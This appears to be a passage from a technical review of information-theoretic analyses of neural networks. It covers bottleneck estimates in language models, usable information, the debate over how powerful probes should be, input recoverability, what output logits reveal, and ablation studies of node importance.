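Conklin and colleagues say that smaller models struggle to compress. The OLMo2 results fit this claim, but the Pythia results show the opposite. They attribute the difference to model size relative to the amount of training data. Pythia trained on about 300 billion tokens, roughly 7.5% of what the smallest OLMo2 model received, so in their view the small Pythia model had less to compress and the larger one had not finished expanding. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results, and the two model families also differ in their data and training recipes.

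Conklin and colleagues also divided up the information by context. They subtracted the information about the last token from the information about the last two to find what the earlier token adds. Strings of up to four tokens explained most of the measured entropy, and single tokens explained more of it in the smallest OLMo2 model than in the larger ones. Rare strings inflate these figures. If a four-token string occurs only once in the sample, it identifies the entire context, so anything the activations encode about earlier text counts as information about those four tokens. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that their four-token estimates are noisy.

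### A ratio and a loose bound

The paper summarises a model in one number, optimality, which is I(T;Y) divided by I(X;T). A model with an optimality of 1 lies on the line I(T;Y) = I(X;T). The paper treats this line as the bottleneck bound, although according to a footnote it is generally looser than the true information curve.

How much looser the bound is depends on how well X predicts Y. Suppose X is a fair coin and Y matches it 90% of the time. A perfect copy of X lies on the true curve, because no representation carries more information about Y, but its ratio is only 0.53. The ratio can't exceed (1 − 2 · 0.1)² = 0.64 for any representation of this X, and the representations that come close are copies so noisy that they carry almost no information about X or Y. The ratio can therefore rise while a representation gets worse at predicting Y, and its distance from 1 doesn't measure distance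 from the optimum.

Backing off to short strings also complicates the comparison between I(T;Y) and I(X;T). The data processing inequality guarantees that I(T;Y) is no greater than I(X;T) only if T depends on the text through X alone. When X is just the last token, T also depends on earlier tokens, which may help predict Y, so I(T;Y) could exceed I(X;T) even without estimation error. In some four-token estimates I(T;Y) appeared to exceed I(X;T), which Conklin and colleagues attribute to sparse data.

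Sparse data also bring the ratio closer to 1. If every string before and after a position occurs only once, H(T|X) and H(T|Y) are averages over the same individual activations, so the two estimates of mutual information are identical. Longer strings are rarer, which alone would produce the trend Conklin and colleagues found, with ratios closer to 1 for longer strings. They concluded from this trend that models compress contextual information more optimally. The one-token ratios, which they use for their main comparison with benchmark scores, are much less affected by sparsity.

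Conklin and colleagues tried to compute the true curve with an iterative method from the original bottleneck work, but it converged only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens. In the largest case that worked, the curve levelled off at 0.7 of its maximum, far above the 0.15 that any model reached. They therefore assume a straight line below that point. If both figures are on the same scale, their calculation supports the claim that models are far below the ceiling, but the coin example shows that the curve need not be straight below it.

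### Benchmark scores and preference information

None of this prevents the ratio from being a useful predictor. Conklin and colleagues compared their estimates with the average score of 47 open models, from six families, on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following:

| Measure | Rank correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| I(X;T), one token | −0.38 |
| I(T;Y), one token | 0.08 (not significant) |
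| I(T;Y) / I(X;T), one token | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

The first three measures come from ordinary web text, without any benchmark questions, so a correlation of 0.52 is respectable for something that takes so little compute. But on the IFEval benchmark, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as word counts, the ratio's correlation was only 0.07.

To measure preference information, Conklin and colleagues took pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and used the preferred or rejected label in place of X. The value is high when the activations for preferred and rejected responses have different average directions. It also correlated with the IFEval score, at 0.39. Post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and human preferences, consistently raised preference information in the Llama family,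 but among the Gemma models it did so only in the most recent release.

The correlation of 0.76 is less surprising given that, as Conklin and colleagues note, the preferred responses in this dataset are often also the more relevant or correct ones. A model whose activations separate good answers from bad ones is likely to do well on tests that require good answers. The 47 models are also not independent samples, because models in the same family share data and methods. Conklin and colleagues also report correlations adjusted for parameter count, but this adjustment does not remove differences in the quality of the training data.

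They propose using the ratio to decide when to stop training or which version of a model to keep, but leave testing this to future work. The correlations cannot show that raising the ratio would raise the scores. Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IBNorm*, came closer to testing this kind of effect by adding an operation to the network's normalisation layers that squeezes activations towards their mean. In language models of the LLaMA and GPT-2 designs, the modified layers beat the usual ones by up to 8.75% on two collections of benchmarks. They take this as support for the bottleneck idea, but they directly imposed geometric compression, which could produce the benefit whether or not any information is lost.

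### Other measurements of training

A purely geometric study gives a partial check on the two phases. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured the effective rank of the final layer, roughly the number of directions over which its activations spread. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance along direction i, the effective rank is

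exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

which equals k when the variance is spread evenly over k directions. It uses neither labels nor reference points.

Li and colleagues found a short collapse at the start of training, then a two- to threefold expansion, then a contraction onto the dominant directions. During the expansion, the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short strings in the training text. Accuracy on factual questions improved mainly during the contraction. Conklin and colleagues found the same order of expansion and contraction with a very different method, which strengthens the evidence for it.

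The two groups disagree about scale. Li and colleagues saw all three phases across the Pythia family and even in models below 1 billion parameters, so on their measure small models have no special difficulty compressing. They also saw signs of renewed expansion late in the training of OLMo2 7B, which Conklin and colleagues use as their main example of steady compression. Both groups analysed some of the same models, so the differences probably come from what they measured. Effective rank depends on the overall spread of activations, while I(X;T) also depends on how the activations for one string separate from those for another.

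The thesis behind the estimator also reports a contrary result, from small transformers trained on a single language task. Using binning, Conklin found that their activations became more compressed late in training while information about two-token strings rose. In OLMo2 7B, the estimates for longer strings fell late in training. Whether a model seems to lose or gain information about its input can therefore depend on the string length, the model and the estimator.

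*Exploring Information Processing in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea from layer to layer instead of over training time. It compares each layer with the model's initial representation of the text and with a set of directions for emotions. The hypothesis is that the model compresses its input towards such a task-specific space. Here too, any measured loss of information relative to the initial representation depends on the estimator.

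### The case for studying the whole model

Conklin's companion essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, compares a language model to an MP3, which omits sounds that people cannot hear. The training text takes up tens of terabytes and the finished model only gigabytes, so the model has to discard most of the information in that text and keep what helps to predict text.

That argument is about how much the weights retain of the training data, whereas the information plane is about how much the activations retain of the text the model is currently reading. Nikolaou and colleagues found that a model can keep every token of its prompt, which is possible even if its weights retain little of the training data. The change Conklin and colleagues observed in the activations is better described as rearrangement than as forgetting. Contexts that share a token became less distinct, as a group, from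 other contexts.

They average over every layer because, they argue, complex distributed systems are "not best understood in terms of their parts alone". Most interpretability research studies individual circuits or small groups of nodes, which makes it hard to compare models of different designs or relate the findings to a general theory of learning. A whole-model estimate needs only one run of the model over the sample, so researchers can repeat it throughout training and across dozens of models. Averaging over every layer is a sensible way to compare which models have better representations overall.

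The method is poorly suited to finding what produces a given answer. Two models can have the same average even if their layers are very different, and no step changes an activation to see how the output changes. Li and colleagues ran such a test on SciQ, a multiple-choice science quiz. OLMo2 7B normally answered 97.0% of the questions correctly. When they removed the ten directions along which its activations varied most, it still answered 96.6% correctly, so it could do almost entirely without them. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 15.5%.

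## Information that is present and information that a decoder can use

Suppose a layer has two binary nodes. The first equals the label Y, and the second, R, is a fair coin toss independent of Y. If we replace the first node with Y XOR R, the layer still carries 1 bit about the label, because the two new values together determine the old ones and invertible changes preserve mutual information. But neither node alone now carries any information about Y. If the next layer predicts the label by copying the first node, its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

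Different weights wouldn't solve this. With an activation function such as tanh or the ReLU, a node's output never falls as its weighted sum rises. The label is now 1 exactly when the two nodes differ, and no single node of this kind can compute that. The network would need an extra hidden layer, like the one in the XOR network, to undo the scrambling. Mutual information measures what an ideal decoder could extract, but the next layer is far from ideal.

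### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure that takes the decoder into account. One first chooses a class V of decoders, each of which turns the activations t into a probability for every label. A decoder f pays a loss of −log₂ f(y|t) when the correct label is y, so confident mistakes are expensive. The uncertainty that remains for this class is the lowest average loss that any of its members can reach:

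H_V(Y|T) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(y|t)].

H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss that members of V can reach without seeing T at all, and usable information is the difference:

I_V(T → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T).

Xu and colleagues require that the decoders in V be able to ignore T, so the difference is never negative. If V contains every possible decoder, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors of a numerical target, with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, the formula gives a multiple of R², the share of the target's variance that linear regression explains.

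In the XOR network, let V be logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through a sigmoid to get the probability that Y = 1:

| | Mutual information with Y | Information usable by logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Input (X1, X2) | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Hidden layer (A, B) | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Logistic regression on the input can do no better than give both labels a probability of one half every time, for a loss of one bit. On the hidden layer, it only has to add A and B, and larger weights can bring the loss as close to zero as one likes. Usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit because the hidden layer performs a computation that logistic regression can't. This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, which compares ideal decoders that could do the computation themselves.

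Xu and colleagues give encryption as an example. An intercepted encrypted message has the same mutual information with the enemy's plans as the original text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but a reader without the key learns almost nothing. Decryption therefore creates usable information. They see representation learning the same way. No function of an image's pixels can have more mutual information with the label than the pixels do, but the purpose of learning features is to make the label easier to predict. Usable information also depends on direction. If a function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, its input is much more useful for predicting its output than its output is for predicting its input.

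Measuring only the information that a chosen class of decoders, V, can use avoids some of the problems that mutual information has in deterministic networks. A tanh layer with random weights already has all the label information in the input, so I(T;Y) can't rise during training, but the information usable by a linear decoder can. Multiplying every activation by ten, or adding a constant to a node, makes no difference to a linear decoder with unrestricted weights, because it can adjust them to compensate. Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues proved that for a sufficiently simple class of decoders, such as linear ones with bounded weights, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of examples n grows. However, the result depends on the researcher's choice of V.

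### Strong probes and simple probes

Researchers were already using decoders of this kind, called probes, but disagreed about how powerful a probe should be. The best-known dispute is about language models and grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worked with ELMo, a language model that gives each word a list of activations that depends on the sentence around it. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from these activations. High accuracy might show that ELMo had worked out the grammar, or only that the probe had learned to do so from the training examples. To separate the two, they built a control task in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. The tags follow no linguistic rule, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags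 minus the accuracy on the random ones:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 nodes | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 nodes | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gains a tenth of a percentage point on the real task and can memorise nearly any list of tags, so Hewitt and Liang warned against interpreting its accuracy as a property of ELMo. Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe guesses the part of speech from the word. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) raises the same problem for probes in general: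 when two properties are correlated, a probe for one may be detecting the other.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, drew the opposite conclusion about size. For them, the purpose of a probe is to estimate mutual information. Write Z for the property, such as the part of speech. A probe's average loss on new examples is

loss = H(Z|T) + D,

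where D is the divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, and is never negative. It follows that H(Z) − loss can't exceed I(T;Z). Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the smallest loss gives the tightest one, so one should always use the best probe available. On this view it makes no sense to ask whether the layer encodes the property or the probe has learned the task, because a probe can't predict Z better than the information in T allows.

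They applied this to a multilingual version of BERT, another language model, in 11 languages. Their baseline was fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers whatever the sentence. For parts of speech, the estimate for BERT was higher than for fastText in five languages, by less than 9% of H(Z), and slightly lower in the other six. The estimates for those six must be in the wrong order, because BERT's activations identify the word and so contain everything that fastText offers. So even with 50 probes trained for each estimate, using the strongest probe did not reach the true value. For the grammatical relation between two words, which depends more on context, the estimate for BERT was higher in every language, but by 12% at most.

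Pimentel and colleagues take mutual information as the target of probing and assume that different sentences always produce different activations. Under that assumption, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, so a perfect probe would measure a fact about the language and reveal nothing about BERT. They drew this conclusion themselves and proposed studying how easily a property can be extracted. They knew of no attempt to define ease of extraction rigorously, except possibly the paper by Xu and colleagues.

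People who prefer simple probes have to make a claim about the network instead. *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of how several fields use the idea of representation, explains that a simple decoder can stand in for what the next layer can read, assuming that layer can decode linearly but not nonlinearly. This is about right for one node in the next layer but wrong for the rest of the network, which has further layers that could undo the XOR scrambling. A linear probe's failure therefore shows that the property isn't available in one step, though the network may still recover it later. Hewitt and Liang found an example in sentence structure, where probes with a hidden layer were more accurate than simpler probes (92.3% against 89.0%), and they allowed that a larger probe might be the better choice there.

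Control tasks assume that any memorisation is done by the probe. Pimentel and colleagues objected that learning a language involves a lot of memorisation, so it's odd to penalise a probe for being good at it. Also, once the random tags are fixed, each is a function of the word, and the activations identify the word, so the layer carries full information about the random tags too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported a related problem with a probe that prompts a language model. The probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, which would have made it the least selective of those tested, although another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questioned whether accuracy on a control task is due to the probe alone. When information about both the real and the random tags is present, high selectivity shows that a given probe extracts the real tags more easily.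 This is a weaker claim than the one in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, which takes high selectivity to mean that a representation genuinely encodes a property.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, replied to both sides by rearranging the equation for the loss:

loss = H(Z) − I(T;Z) + D.

For a single layer, H(Z) and I(T;Z) are fixed, so a lower loss can only mean a better probe. Pimentel and colleagues are therefore right about the best estimate. But when the same kind of probe is trained on two layers, the loss may be lower on one because that layer has more information or because the probe fits it better, so Hewitt and Liang's question is sensible. Zhu and Rudzicz also showed that control tasks, scored by loss, have nearly the same error term as the baselines that Pimentel and colleagues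 proposed in their place. Their algebra supports this better than their experiment does. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the two criteria had rank correlations of only 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14 in English, French and Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz called this high agreement because the correlations were about as large as those between the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion, which were also low.

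Most of the disagreement disappears once each side states what it is measuring. The strongest probe is the right tool for estimating mutual information, but mutual information is the same at every layer that keeps its inputs distinct, so estimating it isn't worth much effort. Advocates of simple probes want something closer to usable information, defined for a stated class of decoders. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, which counts only the information a layer offers beyond some other variable. Conditioning on word identity would directly address the problem with ELMo's first layer.

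Low scores can also mislead. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), some probes meant to predict the answer a model was about to write did not train reliably. The paper attributes this to the probes or their training, and warns against treating such a failure as evidence that the information is missing.

### Rebuilding a layer's input from its output

The same tools can measure what a layer keeps of its input. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to rebuild each layer's own input from its output, in nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The filters of a convolutional layer look at one small patch of the layer's input at a time. At every layer, the researchers took one patch from each of 48,000 images, together with the layer's output for that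 patch. They fitted a linear decoder on 40,000 of these pairs and tested it on the other 8,000. Recoverability is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the patches),

which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a decoder that always outputs the average patch. Working with patches keeps the decoder small, so the method can handle networks far too large for counting activation patterns.

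In seven of the nine networks, recoverability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer with filters wider than a single position to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last such layer. In MobileNetV2 it fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 at the last such layer. Each layer is scored on the input it receives, so these values do not measure how much of the original photograph remains. A deep layer can score close to 1 if it preserves nearly all of its input, even when earlier layers have removed most of the information in the photograph.

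The fall has a lot to do with how much a layer has to compress its input. Spiridonov and colleagues counted the directions that account for 98% of the variance in a layer's patches and divided by the number of output channels. Recoverability fell as this ratio rose, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.91. For example, four layers of ResNet50 with identical dimensions had ratios of 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, and their recoverability was 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38 respectively.

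To measure the effect of training, the researchers ran the same patches through layers of the same shape with random weights. If training generally taught layers to discard their input, the trained layers should score consistently lower. They scored lower on average in 10 of 13 networks (the nine, plus four trained on the smaller CIFAR images), but the average differences ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet18. Four of the 13 average differences were also smaller than 0.01 in magnitude, and Spiridonov and colleagues say the choice of decoder could matter for differences that small. Within SqueezeNet, training raised recoverability by 0.167 in layers that reduce the number of channels and lowered it by 0.130 in those with wider filters.

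An average near zero can hide opposing effects. Copying only the directions that the trained weights respond to (their singular vectors) into a random layer raised recoverability in 11 of 13 networks. Copying only the relative strengths of those directions, or only how often each channel is active, lowered it in all 13. In ResNet50, the three effects were +0.035, −0.021 and −0.022, respectively, while training as a whole changed recoverability by −0.003.

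Spiridonov and colleagues present recoverability as related to usable information, not as an estimate of mutual information. Stronger decoders kept recovering more from layers that compress their input, so the values for those layers are lower bounds. Recoverability and mutual information can even rank layers in opposite orders, because R² gives the most weight to the directions in which the input varies most. Suppose an input has one direction of variance 100 and ten independent directions of variance 1, and noise of variance 0.01 is added to every node. From a layer that keeps only the high-variance direction, a decoder can recover about 91% of the input's variance, and the layer has 6.6 bits of mutual information with the input. From a layer that keeps only the other ten directions, a decoder can recover 9%, but the layer has 33 bits. Spiridonov and colleagues found such reversals in Gaussian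 models of four ResNet18 layers. In two of the deeper layers, the trained filters carried less mutual information than random ones at every noise level, yet at low noise a linear decoder could reconstruct more of the input from the trained filters.

### What survives in a model's output scores

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) followed information to a language model's last step, which gives every possible next token a score, or logit. The model uses these scores to pick its next token. The researchers showed three models an image, asked whether it contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere, and told them to reply in one word. An ideal bottleneck would keep only the information needed to answer yes or no.

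Many of the images were computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects, some with added noise or blur, which tended to switch the models' answers from yes to no. Fedzechkina and colleagues trained linear probes to predict features of each scene, first from the hidden layers and then from growing sets of the highest final scores. These are the accuracies for LLaVA-7B, averaged over classes, where "target" means the object in the question:

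| Feature | Guessing | Best hidden layer | Top 2 scores | All yes/no variants | Top 30–40 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of noise | 33% | 100% | 49% | 68% | 83% |
| Target's colour | 12% | 81% | 14% | 41% | 78% |
| Target's shape | 33% | 100% | 34% | 49% | 86% |
| Target's material | 50% | 80% | 52% | 59% | 67% |
| Target's size | 50% | 85% | 55% | 65% | 70% |

The probes could recover little from the top two scores, for "yes" and "no", except about noise. Even then, the error in predicting the noise level on these scenes was more than three quarters of what guessing would give, although Fedzechkina and colleagues describe noise as predictable with high accuracy from two scores. With 30 to 40 scores, the probes recovered much of the information they could read from the hidden layers, including features of the target that the question had not mentioned and, less reliably, facts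 about other objects. Even with only the 20 highest scores for each reply, which many commercial interfaces make available, the probes beat chance on many features, which is a privacy risk for anyone who uploads a picture.

The study measured the accuracy of linear probes, and measuring mutual information would give quite different results. If the top two scores were recorded precisely enough, they would identify almost every image in the dataset, so I(X;T) would be close to its maximum whether T was two scores, forty scores or a hidden layer. A linear decoder, however, can extract more from forty scores than from two, and more still from a hidden layer. Part of this increase may come from the probe having more weights when it is given more scores.

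The target's colour is easy to read from the top 40 scores, but a model that always gives the highest-scoring token uses those scores only to find the highest one. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a minimal example of scores that contain information the model's answer doesn't reflect. Suppose a model has two possible answers, 0 and 1, which are equally often correct. It always gives answer 0 a score of 0, and it gives answer 1 a score of −2 when 0 is correct and −1 when 1 is correct. Anyone who sees the scores can work out the correct answer every time, but the model always answers 0, because 0 has the higher score, and is wrong half the time.

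In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the last layer found the correct answer in 73.9% of the cases where the model had just given a wrong one, 37 times the chance rate. A good decoder thus shows what information can be read from a layer, but the network may use other information from that layer, or none. In the extreme case, which *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states as a proposition, a probe can decode a property perfectly even though changing that property never changes the network's output. Only an experiment that changes the property can rule this out.

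## Whether a node that carries information matters to the output

A node can carry a lot of information about the label without the network relying on it, and a node that carries little can still be necessary. Issitt and colleagues find that training concentrates the label information in a small share of a layer's channels, for example, but this alone doesn't show that the output depends mainly on those channels. A slightly larger XOR network is enough to show both kinds of mismatch.

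### Removing nodes from a larger XOR network

Suppose we add one layer before A and B and another after them. The first has two nodes, which pass copies of X1 and X2 to A and B. The second has three nodes, E, F and G, each of which adds A and B and therefore equals the label. E and F connect to the output node with a weight of 1, and G with a weight of 0. The network outputs 1 if the output node's sum exceeds ½ and 0 otherwise, which is correct for all four inputs.

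Ablation means removing a node, usually by fixing its activation at one value for every input, to see how the output changes. Fixing nodes at 0 in this network has the following effects:

| Node fixed at 0 | Its information about the label | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of X1 | 0 bits | 50% |
| Copy of X2 | 0 bits | 50% |
| A | 0.311 bits | 75% |
| B | 0.311 bits | 75% |
| E | 1 bit | 100% |
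| F | 1 bit | 100% |
| G | 1 bit | 100% |
| E and F together | 1 bit | 50% |

G carries everything there is to know about the label, but its outgoing weight is zero, so it does nothing.

The copies of X1 and X2 are the opposite case. Neither carries any information about the label by itself, but if the copy of X1 is stuck at 0, the network outputs X2, which is correct only when X1 is 0.

E and F are duplicates. Removing either one lowers the output node's sum for label 1 from 2 to 1, which is still above ½, so the network still answers 1. Removing both makes the sum always 0, so the network always answers 0.

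In this network, removing a single node reduces accuracy less when that node carries more information. As I(node;Y) rises from 0 to 0.311 to 1 bit, the loss of accuracy falls from 50 to 25 to 0 percentage points. The example is contrived, but trained networks can show a similar reversal.

### Redundancy, synergy and an unfinished definition

E and F are redundant because each carries the same bit about the label. The copies of X1 and X2 are synergistic because together they carry a bit that neither carries alone. Measuring nodes one at a time counts redundant information more than once and misses synergistic information.

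Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, is an attempt to separate the two. For a pair of nodes it divides the information about the label into a redundant part R, a part unique to each node (U_A and U_B), and a synergistic part S:

I(A;Y) = R + U_A

I(B;Y) = R + U_B

I(A,B;Y) = R + U_A + U_B + S.

None of the parts can be negative. For the two copies, the left-hand sides of the equations are 0, 0 and 1, so S must be 1 bit. For E and F, all three left-hand sides are 1, so R must be 1 bit. Neither case requires any further definition.

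The three equations don't settle A and B because they have four unknowns. Here the left-hand sides are 0.311, 0.311 and 1, which leaves S = 0.377 + R, with R anywhere from 0 to 0.311 bits. Researchers therefore have to define one of the parts, and they disagree about how.

Williams and Beer's own definition takes each value of the label, compares how much the two nodes reveal about it, and counts the smaller amount as redundant. A and B reveal equal amounts about each label, so all 0.311 bits count as redundant. But A and B are never both 1 for the same input, so one can object that they reveal the same amount of information but not the same information. A stricter definition would count only what both nodes determine separately, which is nothing for A and B. The synergy is then 0.377 bits, instead of 0.689 bits under the first definition. The number of parts also grows quickly, from 4 for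 two nodes to 166 for four, so applying the full decomposition to a layer of 100 nodes is infeasible.

Amjad and colleagues still hope that a similar decomposition could correct the importance assigned to individual nodes. They would assign little importance to nodes whose information is entirely redundant, and they suggest that unique information may deserve more emphasis in deep layers and synergistic information more emphasis in shallow ones. This would correct the importance of the copies of X1 and X2, but not that of G. The decomposition describes how activations relate to labels, and G has exactly the same activations as E and F, differing from them only in a weight.

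### Two readings of a low value

Fang, Wang and Yamaguchi (2018), in *Dissecting Deep Learning Networks*, used single-node information to look for nodes that a network might not need. They trained two convolutional networks, LeNet and the more densely connected DenseNet, on MNIST and measured how much information each kernel (one of a convolutional layer's filters) carried about the digit. They treated a kernel's whole output map, 196 numbers in the first block of layers, as one variable. Many kernels in LeNet's first block had high values for all ten digits, which they interpreted as a sign of repeated or similar kernels. Many in its second block had low values for every digit, and they called these less effective. They suggested that removing such kernels could make networks more efficient.

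This approach could mislead, because the XOR copies would also look ineffective. The study's own results also suggest caution, since first-block kernels in DenseNet had lower values than those in LeNet, yet the two networks were almost equally accurate, at 99.23% and 99.22%. Its use of the kernel density method is another reason for caution, because its fully connected network has the same 96.93% accuracy as the one for which Geiger reported an impossibly low estimate of label information.

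Shine, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear reconfiguration of network edges, topology and information content*, interpreted low values in nearly the opposite way. They applied tools that neuroscientists use on brain scans to a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 nodes. One tool, modularity, measures how strongly a network divides into tightly connected groups with few links between them. Early in training, the average node's information about the digit rose in both hidden layers. Later, at about the time modularity began to fall, this information dropped in the first hidden layer but kept rising in the second. Shine and colleagues took the drop to mean that the first layer's nodes were specialising, supplying features for the second layer to combine instead of tracking the digit directly.

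Values in LeNet's second block also tended to fall towards the end of training. In both studies of digit classifiers, then, nodes lost label information during training. One group suspects that these nodes contribute little to the output, while the other interprets the loss as a useful division of labour. Either could be right about its own network, since a low value is consistent with both explanations.

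A node's information can still be related to its weights. Shine and colleagues found that a pixel's information about the digit had a correlation of 0.965 with how much its outgoing weights changed early in training. However, this result concerns pixels in a dataset where a few central strokes distinguish most digits, and it shows only where training changed the weights. Finding out what the finished network depends on requires interfering with it.

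### Removing one node at a time

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) compared the information that nodes carry with the effect of removing them. They tested three image classifiers: a fully connected network with two hidden layers for MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet. They fixed one node at zero, or one whole channel in the convolutional networks, and measured how much the loss on test images rose.

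Their main measure of what a node carries was not mutual information but class selectivity,

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the node's average activation for the class with the highest average, and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. The score is 1 if only one class activates the node and 0 if all classes activate it equally. Amjad and colleagues later used an information-theoretic relative, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) selectivity. This is the largest divergence, over all classes, between the node's activations for that class and its activations in general.

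These measures can rank nodes very differently from mutual information. Take ten equally common digits and two nodes that output only 0 or 1:

| Node | Mutual information | Class selectivity | KL selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equals 1 for one digit only | 0.47 bits | 1 | 3.32 bits |
| Equals 1 for five of the ten digits | 1 bit | 0.38 | 1 bit |

The second node carries more information about the digit on average, but both selectivity scores are higher for the first. Morcos and colleagues similarly found that in trained networks, batch normalisation, which standardises activations during training, lowered the class selectivity of channels and raised their mutual information.

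Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. Its rank correlation with the damage from removal was 0.095 on MNIST, where many highly selective nodes could be removed with little effect, and −0.428 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing others. The negative correlation on CIFAR-10 means that removing selective channels raised the loss less than removing other channels did. It doesn't show that highly selective channels harm performance, as Morcos and colleagues suggested they might, because removing a harmful channel would lower the loss.

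They then repeated the comparison with mutual information in place of selectivity. The results were somewhat less consistent, and mutual information seemed to have some relationship to importance in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network, but on the whole it was also a poor predictor. The better-known figure of −0.428 is for selectivity, so the mutual information result is the one that bears on whether a node that carries information matters to the output.

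Morcos and colleagues also removed more and more channels from 192 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different settings, and scored how well each network's accuracy held up. This score had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on test images, so networks that generalise well tend to cope better with losing individual nodes. Removing a single node from such a network may do little damage for a measure to predict, which makes the test harder to interpret.

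### Removing many nodes in order

Amjad and colleagues considered removing single nodes too weak a test, so they removed nodes cumulatively. They ranked the nodes by some measure, removed them one by one from the bottom or the top of the ranking, and compared the accuracy along the way with that under removal in random order. If the measure identifies useful nodes, accuracy should be higher than under random removal when the lowest-ranked nodes are removed first, and lower when the highest-ranked nodes are removed first.

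The networks were fully connected, with two hidden layers of 100 nodes for MNIST and FashionMNIST, and four hidden layers of 250, 500, 250 and 500 nodes for CIFAR-10. The results are averages over 50 training runs of each set-up, or 35 for CIFAR-10.

When all the hidden nodes of a ReLU network trained on MNIST were ranked together by mutual information, removing the least informative nodes first did more damage than removing nodes at random. The difference was mild in networks trained with a penalty on large weights and severe in networks trained with dropout, a form of regularisation that switches off random nodes at each training step.

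This happens because nodes in the second hidden layer carry more information about the label than nodes in the first, so a ranking of the whole network puts first-layer nodes at the bottom. With dropout, nearly all the nodes removed early came from the first layer. Those nodes supply the general features that the second layer uses to build its class-specific ones, much as the copies of X1 and X2 supply A and B.

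Ranking the nodes within each layer separately reversed the result. In most of the ReLU networks, removing a layer's least informative nodes did less damage than removing nodes at random, and removing its most informative nodes did more. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Amjad and colleagues conclude that researchers should not compare the mutual information of nodes in different layers, and should prune layer by layer if they use such a measure.

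KL selectivity gave broadly similar results, except in the second hidden layer on FashionMNIST, where removing the least selective nodes was worse than removing nodes at random. Removing the least informative nodes was still a sensible choice in that layer.

The individual layers also varied a good deal:

| Layer | Effect of removal |
|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, second hidden layer (100 nodes) | Losing the 50 lowest-ranked nodes had a negligible effect |
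| CIFAR-10, third hidden layer (250 nodes) | Losing about 70 active nodes ended classification; losing all the others had a negligible effect |
| CIFAR-10, fourth hidden layer (500 nodes) | Classification ended only after the loss of about 250 top-ranked nodes, although 100 of these were enough for full accuracy |

Much of the measure's success in the third layer of the CIFAR-10 network is almost automatic, because most nodes in that layer are inactive. A ReLU node that outputs 0 for every input carries no information, and fixing it at 0 changes nothing, so any measure that can tell active nodes from inactive ones will do well there. Amjad and colleagues note that inactive nodes strengthen the correlation. The fourth layer is a better test of whether the measure can separate useful nodes from spare ones, and there it failed to distinguish the 100 nodes that would have been enough from the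 many others that could have replaced them.

In the first hidden layer on CIFAR-10, the ranking was hardly better than a random order. The nodes in that layer varied a lot but individually carried little label information, so Amjad and colleagues suspect that they carry it jointly (synergy). For sigmoid networks the correlation with importance was very weak, and for networks with batch normalisation the results were inconclusive. The positive finding therefore covers only fully connected ReLU networks without batch normalisation.

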